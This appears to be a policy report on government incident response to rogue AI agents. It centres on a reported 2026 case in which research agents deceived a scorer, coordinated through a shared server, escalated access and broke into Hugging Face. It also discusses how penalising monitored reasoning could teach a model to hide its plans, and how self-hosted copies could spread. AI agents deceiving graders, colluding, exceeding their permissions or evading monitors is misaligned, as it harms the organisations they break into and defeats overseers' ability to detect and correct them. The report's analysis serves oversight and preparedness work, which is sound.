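The US agencies' October practices include advice on "training-safe recovery". National Law Review explains that if an incident happens during training, the developer's repair should not reinforce the behaviour that caused it or make similar behaviour harder to detect. Malware responders do not face this problem, because deleting a malicious program does not affect how later ones behave.

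If a developer only patched the server and then resumed training on records that still gave high scores to successful cheats, the training would make cheating more likely. To prevent this, the developer would also need to remove those runs or correct their scores, and fix the tasks that produced them.

It would also have to decide which version of the model to restart from. The practices recommend rebuilding from a verified baseline, but the behaviour may be older than the incident. OpenAI had trained the internal model while an earlier message board was in use, so a copy saved in late June might already have learned to look for a message board. The first known message dates from 12 May. Restarting from a version saved before then would be safer but would lose weeks of training.

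A subtler danger is that a correction could make the behaviour harder to detect. The agents in July often wrote openly about deceiving the scorer, which let investigators reconstruct their motives. If the developer penalised the model whenever a monitor found such a plan in its reasoning, the model could avoid the penalty by giving up the plan or by no longer writing it down. The monitor's results would improve in either case.

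Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI tries to avoid training on its models' written reasoning. They think this might help explain why the agents seemed unconcerned that a scorer could read their reasoning. If so, the policy preserved useful evidence. A developer that abandoned it after an incident might get a model that appears better behaved but lose its best warning of another incident.

OpenAI plans to use graders that look at how an agent did a task as well as whether it succeeded. An agent will earn a reward for correctly identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. Other training will teach agents to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents and to stay within their permissions on long tasks.

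This training addresses the causes OpenAI found, but has its own risks. An agent might learn to call any difficult task impossible, so the training needs some tasks that are very hard but solvable. The agent might also learn to please the new graders, as the July agents tried to please an imaginary one. Keeping some tests and monitors entirely out of training would give the developer a more reliable measure of whether it had worked.

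The practices also suggest replaying the recorded incident to see whether the strengthened controls would have caught it. This is a good test of the controls, but it gives little evidence about whether the model would try something different next time.

### Who could check a repair

CISA can ask whether a company has installed a patch, and a scan will often confirm the answer. Checking whether retraining has corrected a model's behaviour takes much more work. To be 95% confident that an agent misbehaves in fewer than one run in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 runs with no misbehaviour, and the runs would have to resemble the agent's real work.

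The outside review of the July attack gives some idea of the resources needed to find and correct the cause. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and used roughly $400,000 in computing credits, even though they were not asked to find the cause in training or judge the repair. They also depended on nine OpenAI researchers to explain the data.

CAISSI and AISI are the public bodies best suited to this work because their staff already test advanced models. In July, CAISSI's parent, NIST, started a programme that tests models on data withheld from their developers, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. Checking a repair requires this kind of test because developers cannot train a model to pass questions they have never seen.

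To establish that a repair had dealt with the cause, CAISI or AISI would need more than testing experience. They would have to compare versions of the model from before and after the repair and examine the training records, and neither has a general power to demand these. OpenAI's summary of its planned repairs does not mention a check by any public body.

### When an incident goes down as a break-in

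One objection to making cybersecurity agencies responsible for rogue AI agents is that labelling an agent's actions a cybersecurity incident could hide misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. An agency might record an intrusion, confirm that the victim had fixed the flaw and changed its passwords, and close the case without anyone having corrected the model.

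Something similar happened inside OpenAI. On 27 June, responders saw that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and let a test continue. Those who handled the server's takeover in July did competent security work, but the leaders of the response did not understand why the messages mattered. Rebuilding the server erased the message board, and the agents soon made another.

OpenAI employs specialists in model behaviour, yet its security staff still did not understand what they saw. A government agency without such specialists would probably do no better.

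On the other hand, the October practices ask developers to find the root cause of an incident as well as fix the vulnerability the agent exploited, according to *США разработали протокол на случай выхода ИИ-агентов из-под контроля* (2026), a Russian trade-press article. Developers' voluntary reports should also focus on the unsanctioned actions and the explanation for them. A developer that followed this advice would find it hard to treat the July attack as an ordinary break-in.

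Security failures were also causes. Many of OpenAI's research tasks shared one Artifactory credential, which agents used to obtain administrator rights in June. The company had monitors that read agents' reasoning, but did not run them on these tests. An agency that treated the whole affair as an alignment problem might excuse weak security that any competent auditor would criticise.

The risk of mislabelling therefore depends more on whether anyone receives an explanation of the model's behaviour than on the word "cyber". Providing that explanation is voluntary, while some reports of break-ins will become compulsory. Lawyers may also restrict what a company shares. National Law Review advises companies to run investigations under a lawyer's direction where appropriate, to preserve legal privilege, which can keep the findings confidential. This is ordinary legal advice, but following it could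 mean that an agency receives a full account of the stolen passwords and very little information about the model.

### Deterrence and liability

Governments try to deter hackers by arresting them, charging them in their absence or freezing their money, but none of this would deter an AI agent. The agents in July often tried to get round automated security checks but rarely wrote about avoiding detection by people, and there is no sign that the prospect of punishment would have stopped them. Governments therefore have to put pressure on the people and companies that build and run agents.

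Criminal law may not apply to an AI developer when nobody intended the attack. After OpenAI admitted its involvement, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had "no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. It was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint to law enforcement.

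A civil claim for negligence looks more promising, because the victim would have to show that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the damage, not that OpenAI wanted the attack. The alerts of 27 June and 5 July would help the victim argue that OpenAI could have foreseen what happened. OpenAI could reply that the agents used previously unknown flaws and that the damage was limited.

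But the threat of a lawsuit may discourage a developer from investigating, because a thorough inquiry into training could produce the best evidence against the developer. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge a related problem. They knew that a critical report might make developers less willing to invite outside researchers, and this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

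Strict liability would reduce this problem because a developer would have to pay for the damage whether or not it was careless, so not knowing the cause would no longer protect it. However, the developer would have a stronger reason to hide that the agent was its own. Strict liability would also help little with a self-hosted copy if the person who started it had disappeared. The developer of a published model might be easy to find, but a court could reasonably question how far that developer should be liable for a stranger's use of the model.

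### Stopping an agent before it does damage

Lawsuits and retraining both happen after the damage is done. In his statement of 4 August, the NCSC's Ollie Whitehouse called for safeguards and real-time oversight, and warned that detecting an incident after the fact would not be enough on its own. The UK Defence Journal reported that he referred to "human-like deceptive behaviour" by AI models on the open internet but did not discuss individual cases. That week AISI also said, in a warning quoted by UKTN, that harm can come from capable agents inside research organisations as well as from people who misuse models already on the market.

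OpenAI's findings support Whitehouse's view on oversight. The company calculates that its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But OpenAI had improved the system using what it learned from that attack, so a new kind of misbehaviour might be harder to spot.

An alert also has to lead to action. OpenAI now expects its responders to pause any activity that triggers one of its most severe alerts unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rule might have stopped the test on 27 June if OpenAI had classed that alert as severe.

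## Proposals for dividing responsibility

Neither the United States nor Britain has publicly named an agency to take charge of a self-hosted AI agent that nobody controls. A cybersecurity agency could lead the whole response, or it could look after victims and networks while an AI institute dealt with the model. Alternatively, a central unit close to the president or prime minister could direct everyone else.

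Whichever arrangement a government chooses, someone must have a duty to watch for rogue or self-replicating AI agents, the authority to act, suitable staff and tools, and responsibility for any failure. Most published proposals are more specific about what governments should prepare than about who should be in charge.

### A cybersecurity agency in charge throughout

Nobody appears to have published a full case for this arrangement, which is reconstructed here from several documents that each support part of it. It still deserves attention because victims already report break-ins to these agencies, so governments could end up with it by default.

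The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for adding AI incidents to existing response doctrine, which seems to favour existing incident responders. Raunak and Cihon quote a more detailed instruction to equip incident response teams for AI, for example with "fly-away kits", the portable equipment that responders take to a victim's site. But the plan gave this task to NIST and its AI centre CAISSI (then called CAISI), working with industry. CISA's task was mainly to revise its playbooks for federal departments, so the plan gives only limited support for putting CISA in command.

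CISA also published a playbook in January 2025 for working with companies on AI security incidents. According to Raunak and Cihon, the playbook's definition of an incident covers events that jeopardise an AI system, other systems that the AI system enables or creates, or the information on any of them. Their examples include prompt injection and the theft of a model. The definition would therefore cover the theft of weights used to make a self-hosted copy, but not the copying of a published model, at least until the copy broke into something.

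The playbook grew out of two exercises in 2024. In the first, CISA brought more than 50 specialists to a Microsoft building in Virginia for four hours to work through a cybersecurity incident involving an AI-enabled system. The FBI, the NSA, OpenAI and Amazon's cloud business took part, so some of the organisations that would have to cooperate in a real case have practised together. The second tested a draft of the playbook with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure, according to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. CISA's descriptions focus on sharing information when someone attacks an AI system and don't mention an agent leaving its developer's control. The published list of participants for the Virginia exercise does not include the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor.

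*The Rise of AI Agents*, from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, recommends that the White House direct agencies such as CISA to expand information-sharing forums. These would cover unintended behaviour by agents as well as attacks on them. Companies would contribute anonymised incident reports and test results, and the agencies would help develop public tools for testing agents. This would give CISA much of the information it now lacks about what agents do. However, anonymised reports are more useful for learning from an incident than for stopping one, because a victim needs to know whose agent is in its network.

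The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by several leading AI developers, also prefers to build on existing institutions. Its slides for NIST's workshop in May, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), recommend using their strengths for incident response and warn governments not to assume that a duty to report can substitute for the ability to respond. Developers may have their own reasons for preferring a familiar agency to a new regulator, but the warning is sound, because even if CISA received a perfect report of a self-hosted copy, it would still have to persuade a cloud company to act on it.

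The best argument for putting CISA or the NCSC in charge is that the response could start quickly. A hospital could call the agency, and the agency could start work, before either knew whether the intruder was a person or an AI agent. One agency head would also answer to the legislature for the result. The difficulties would come later, when responders needed to predict the model's behavior or force a company to cooperate.

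### Whether the agencies have the capacity

CISA would be taking on this work after losing roughly a third of its workforce between the start of 2025 and May 2026, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack*. The president's budget for the following year proposed cutting as much as $707 million and up to 766 more full-time posts, about a quarter of the staff. CISA's acting director told employees that the agency planned to hire more than 300 people for its most important roles, but 300 hires would offset less than half of the proposed job cuts.

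CISA had also lost influence. It had not replaced its chief AI officer, and other agencies received access to Anthropic's Mythos model before it did. The acting director joined early White House calls about the hacking risks from such models, but one industry source quoted by Axios called the agency "at the table, not in the game". A draft executive order would have had CISA help the Treasury set up a clearing house for software flaws, although finding and warning about such flaws had been CISA's central role.

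Several of these claims come from unnamed sources and predate the Hugging Face attack. Even before the cuts, some experts doubted how well CISA protected critical infrastructure, which suggests that restoring its budget would not be enough.

More direct evidence comes from an incident at CISA itself in May 2026, when the agency learned that keys to its cloud accounts were in a public code repository. According to Help Net Security's *CISA folds its own hard-won lessons into coordinated vulnerability disclosure guidance* (2026), the researcher who found them had sent nine emails without an answer, and CISA eventually learned of the leak through a reporter. CISA had no playbook for incidents involving cloud services or GitHub, so its staff had to write one while responding. Replacing the keys also took longer than they expected.

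A search for self-hosted copies would require much the same skills. Responders would have to deal with cloud accounts, cancel stolen keys and take messages from strangers seriously. CISA published an account of its mistakes and has been improving its reporting channels, so it may do better next time, but it would be unwise to assume it already has the expertise.

The NCSC's capacity is harder to judge from outside because it is part of GCHQ, and the British government publishes GCHQ's spending only as part of a total for its intelligence agencies. In the year to August 2026, 337 incidents needed the NCSC's support, nearly one a day. The centre could probably lend people to an urgent case for a week, but a six-month search for hidden copies or a permanent duty to watch for them would compete with its ordinary work.

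### Dividing the work by task

The United States already divides responsibility for serious cyber incidents. In July 2016 President Obama signed Presidential Policy Directive 41 (PPD-41), which gives each agency a task that stays the same however large the incident becomes. The Department of Homeland Security, now acting through CISA, helps victims limit the damage. The Justice Department, acting mainly through the FBI, pursues the culprits. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence supports both with intelligence. All of them can start at once, without anyone having to decide whether a break-in is mainly a crime or a technical emergency.

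For a significant incident, the agencies form a temporary coordination group, as they did in December 2020 after the SolarWinds intrusion. The group agrees on priorities and shares information, but each agency keeps its own powers and chain of command. CSIS's *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack* describes CISA as the national coordinator in a major attack, responsible for organising the civilian government's domestic cybersecurity work. That role does not let CISA overrule the FBI if they disagree about when to disconnect a server.

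A self-hosted agent adds tasks that PPD-41 does not assign. Somebody has to identify the model, test how it behaves, predict what the copies will do when they lose a server, and look for signs that a person is directing them. If a developer later claims to have fixed the cause, somebody has to check the claim.

CAISI and AISI seem the best candidates, but their staff would need to be on call at weekends and practise working with evidence from a live intrusion. The model's developer would know more about it than either institute, but would have a stake in the findings. If the model was a published one from a Chinese company, the developer might not help at all.

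The NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center is another possibility. It appears to be the agency's Artificial Intelligence Security Center, renamed after the September 2026 order on terminology. Under the old name, it joined other agencies in publishing advice in December 2025 on using AI in industrial equipment, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology*. *NSA Urges Stronger Security Measures for Model Context Protocol Deployments* (Jamison, 2026) reports on the centre's later guidance about a widely used standard for connecting AI systems to other services.

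Since then the centre has helped write the October practices, which make it one of the recipients of developers' voluntary reports, as The Vanguard USA notes. Its known work is therefore giving advice and receiving information. There is no public sign that it hunts for agents or disables them, although the NSA, its parent agency, would be unlikely to advertise such work. The NSA might find a copy on a foreign network that CISA could not see. But its main business is foreign intelligence, and strict limits on its activities inside the United States would make it an awkward choice for examining servers in Virginia.

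Nobody appears to have set out this division as a complete plan either, but it is the closest to what the US government now does. The government has separate channels for reporting break-ins and for reporting agents' behaviour.

The main risk is that neither agency would connect a victim's report with a developer's, much as Hugging Face and OpenAI each had only half of the evidence in July 2026. Requiring each agency to immediately show the other any report involving an AI agent would reduce this risk, with few drawbacks other than companies' worries about who might read their reports.

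Accountability would also be less clear. In Britain, GCHQ comes under the foreign secretary, while AISI is part of the technology department. If a copy escaped while the NCSC and AISI each waited for the other to act, two ministers could each tell Parliament, with some justification, that the other's staff should have stepped in.

### A separate body or a central crisis unit

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) proposed a federal office solely to prepare for AI emergencies. The office would forecast dangerous capabilities, talk regularly to developers, write response plans and alert the president when necessary. Wasil and colleagues modeled it on the White House pandemic preparedness office, set up after COVID-19.

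The main concern behind the proposal for a special office is that warnings may never reach anyone who can act on them. A junior official might hear something alarming from a developer and not know whom to tell, or a senior official might not understand why it mattered. OpenAI's own responders missed the importance of an alert in this way in June 2026. A special office could help because its staff would know what to look for and whom to contact.

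Wasil and colleagues would have the new office supplement cybersecurity agencies, and would still give CISA some of the work. They suggest that CISA or the AI Safety Institute could regularly interview developers' employees, and that the government could add AI specialists to an existing hotline, such as CISA's. They also want agencies to agree in advance what each will do and to practise it in drills.

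The proposal is less helpful once a copy of the system is outside the developer's control. Its steps for the first 48 hours include halting the dangerous system's development, securing its weights and gathering AI and national security experts. Those steps make sense while the developer still has the only copy. Wasil and colleagues concentrate on prevention in their scenario about stolen weights because they think a government would have few options after a theft. That is a good reason to protect the weights, but somebody would still have to look for the servers running any copy that got out.

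*Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, would make CAISSI the lead agency for AI risks across the government and give it enough funding for that role. It would also create a working group under the National Security Council and the White House science office. It recommends that CISA involve AI companies and experts in revising its response playbooks, and it calls for regular exercises with government and industry. The proposal is harder to classify because it combines a central forum with something close to the division between CISA and CAISSI. Being the lead agency for a risk is different from commanding a response, so it is less clear which of the two agencies would give instructions during an incident.

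In RAND's study of loss-of-control emergencies, Somani and colleagues recommend a shared definition, criteria for detection and better information sharing, including tracking of computing resources. They want governments to consider mandatory reporting, and they call for closer coordination among developers, AI institutes and the relevant departments. Their main recommendations do not name a cybersecurity agency, or anyone else, to lead. They consider ordinary security tools essential, so any central unit would still depend on the people who operate those tools.

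The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, makes a distinction similar to the Frontier Model Forum's. It notes that California, New York and the European Union have adopted rules on reporting AI incidents, but that the United States has no federal plan for responding to a system that crosses a dangerous threshold. It adds that no US agency can verify where the most powerful AI chips are or what is running on them. This would hinder a search for self-hosted copies equally whether CISA or the White House led it.

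*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) comes closer to giving one agency full responsibility. Developers would notify a single government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident. The agency could coordinate emergency containment, investigate the cause with access to the model, and then require stronger security. An incident would be any event that weakened the developer's case that its system did not threaten national security, so many near-misses would count. Neither CISA nor CAISI has these powers. But the process begins when a developer discovers an incident, which may never happen with a published model.

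### The Super Intelligence Force

The United States has created a body that sounds like a central crisis unit, the Super Intelligence Force. President Trump announced it on 4 October 2026, after promising a body modelled on the Space Force, a branch of the US military. According to the announcement in ETV Bharat's *Trump Confirms National Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton As New AI Czar* (2026), it will coordinate federal efforts to keep the United States ahead in AI while protecting Americans' interests. It will also coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, infrastructure operators, consumers and religious organisations.

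Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the Force. The other named leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. None of them comes from CISA or CAISI. The Force reports to the president and his chief of staff, so it could get a decision quickly in an emergency. The announcement does not give it responders, a hotline or the power to order a company to act.

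The Super Intelligence Force's immediate job is to write a report within 120 days, which would make it due around the beginning of February 2027. STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026), citing Reuters, says the Force should examine how organisations report AI-related breaches and other incidents, and how the government could respond better under its existing authorities. Because of this limit, the Force could recommend a clearer division of work without waiting for Congress, but it could not give agencies powers they lack.

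The Force is a policy review with unusually senior leaders, but it may become more than that. Clayton's current office already has the intelligence task under PPD-41, and he helped establish a cybersecurity practice at his former law firm, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. The Force could name a lead agency in its report. It could also try to run a response itself, but it would have to borrow almost all the staff it needed.

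### Britain's lead department

Britain normally gives one government department the lead for each kind of emergency. When several departments need to act together, ministers and officials meet in COBR, the Cabinet Office's crisis committee. So a central crisis body already exists, but Britain needs to establish which department should bring it a rogue AI incident.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology would probably be responsible for an out-of-control AI agent. In February 2026, a Cabinet Office minister told Parliament that the department's AI risk register includes loss-of-control scenarios, and that the National Risk Register, which helps departments plan for emergencies, treats AI as a chronic risk (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). This category suits gradual changes better than an agent that is already copying itself. Parallel Parliament also records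 that an MP asked in February what mechanisms coordinated preparation for loss of control across government, and that a technology minister replied in March by pointing to research by AISI.

Ken McCallum, director general of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, also raised the risk of autonomous AI systems that might evade human control, in his annual speech on threats in October 2025. He said he was not predicting a scene from a film, and that AI might never intend harm, but that ignoring its potential to cause harm would be reckless. He expected MI5, GCHQ and AISI to be thinking about the problem. He did not claim that MI5 should own it, and all three organisations already have a share in it.

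The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, is more worried about missing powers. According to Whittaker's *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, the centre's September 2025 report concluded that the government lacked the powers to intervene in an AI crisis and relied heavily on companies' voluntary commitments. Longterm Wiki records that the centre published a study in February 2026 of how the government could manage the risk of loss of control. The centre's argument about powers applies whether the NCSC, AISI or COBR is in charge, because giving a decision to a more senior body does not create new legal powers.

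The government's one broad emergency law, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, lets ministers make temporary regulations if an emergency threatens serious damage and ordinary law is not enough. A worldwide outbreak of rogue agents might qualify, but agents running on a few rented servers almost certainly would not. The government is preparing a review of the act and has asked the public for views, according to the UK Government (2026). A parliamentary committee has separately asked witnesses whether relying on a lead department is still the right approach, according to evidence published by UK Parliament. Either inquiry could consider AI agents, though neither is specifically about them.

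China has gone further in bringing AI into its national emergency system. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that China classifies AI security incidents alongside natural disasters, and that a national standards committee issued an emergency response guide for generative AI services in September 2025. This should help officials know when to escalate a case, but it is weaker evidence that they could find a self-hosted copy of an agent or understand what it was doing.

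### The arrangements against the four tests

| Test | Cybersecurity agency alone | Cybersecurity agency and AI institute | Central unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to watch | Good for break-ins, poor for an agent that has not yet harmed anyone | Good if both see each other's reports | Depends on other agencies to pass cases on |
| Authority | Mostly advice and requests | Mostly advice and requests | Quick access to ministers or the president, but no new powers unless a law grants them |
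| Staff and tools | Experienced with networks, few specialists in models | The best match, if the institute can work in an emergency | A small staff that borrows the rest |
| Accountability | One agency head | Two heads who can blame each other | One head, if the government appoints one |

The table assumes that each body has enough staff, which is doubtful for CISA, and that no new laws are passed. A statute could, for example, let CISA order a cloud company to preserve and disconnect a server, which would probably improve the first two arrangements more than moving their staff into a new organisation would. Governments can also combine the arrangements, as CNAS proposes.

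### Three servers in three countries

A hypothetical case shows how the differences might matter. Copies of a published model are running on servers rented with a stolen card from three companies, one in the United States, one in Britain and one in a country whose authorities respond slowly. One copy has broken into an American hospital. Nobody knows whether a person is directing the copies. They exchange messages, so shutting down one server may alert the other copies.

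The times below are illustrative, and the central unit, which has its own staff, is hypothetical. For the British server, the NCSC and AISI would have much the same roles as CISA and CAISI.

| Hours after the first report | CISA alone | CISA and CAISSI | Central unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The hospital calls CISA, which starts helping | The hospital calls CISA, which starts helping | The hospital calls CISA; the unit knows nothing yet |
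| 4 | The American cloud company finds the model and traces of two servers abroad | CISA gets the same information and sends it to CAISSI | CISA has the same information and must decide whether to alert the unit |
| 8 | **CISA has to guess how the copies will react to a shutdown** | CAISSI identifies the model and begins testing it | **The unit may still be waiting for the alert** |
| 12 | CISA, the FBI and the NCSC try to agree on a time to act | **CISA wants to close the servers; CAISSI wants to watch for more copies** | The unit, once alerted, sets a time for everyone |
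| 24 | The American and British servers close; **the third company has not replied** | The same, if the dispute is over | The same, while diplomats contact the third government |
| 72 | The hospital is clean and CISA is ready to close the case | CAISSI is still looking for stored copies | The unit decides whether the emergency is over |

CISA on its own would handle the first few hours well, because the hospital would need the same help as any other victim. By the eighth hour, it would need someone who understood the model. It could ask CAISSI as a favour, but CAISSI might have no one available and no duty to find someone. CISA could also shut down the servers without that advice, as soon as the companies agreed. This would often be the right choice, but it would be a serious mistake if the copies had made backups that start when a server disappears.

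With CAISSI formally involved, the delay would come from a conflict between two sensible aims. Shutting down the American server protects the hospital, while watching its traffic for a few more hours might reveal a fourth copy. The FBI might side with CAISSI because it wants to identify an operator. Under PPD-41 no agency can overrule the others, so the question could go to National Security Council staff who have never seen the case. The agencies could avoid this by agreeing on a rule beforehand, such as disconnecting a copy at once if it can reach life-support equipment and otherwise watching it for no more than six hours.

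The central unit would settle that argument fastest, but it might hear about the case too late. At the fourth hour the hospital's problem still looks like an ordinary break-in with an odd program on a rented server. CISA would overload the unit if it referred every such case, but if it waited for proof of an emergency, responders could miss what Gruetzemacher calls the self-exfiltration window, when a copy still depends on a few machines they can identify. A simple trigger would help, such as alerting the unit whenever responders find a model with no identifiable operator running on servers rented with stolen money. A standing unit could also prepare the contacts and model-analysis tools that officials wanted in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise.

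None of these arrangements solves the problem of the third server. CISA can write to the hosting company, the FBI can ask police in the server's country for help, and a central unit can have a minister call a foreign counterpart. The call might save days if the foreign government trusted the evidence, but it might achieve very little if the company denied any problem or the government suspected the Americans of inventing a rogue agent to gain access to a server.

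The risk of waiting depends on how fast the copies multiply. With the 13-day doubling time from the illustrative budget for rented processors, three copies would still be about three a day later, so responders could spend that day negotiating a simultaneous shutdown. With the 17-hour doubling time for copies that steal processors and set up cheaply, there would be about eight. Responders should then probably close the two servers they can reach and deal with the third afterwards, even though that may warn the copy on it.

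By the third day, the hospital's staff would want to know whether the incident was over, but nobody could prove that no backup of the agent remained in a storage account somewhere. CISA might reasonably close its case once the hospital's network was clean, as it does in other cases. CAISSI would have the skills to keep looking but might lack the staff, and a central unit would be under pressure to move on to the next crisis. Somebody would have to keep checking for months, and a government could assign that job to a named agency before any incident occurred.
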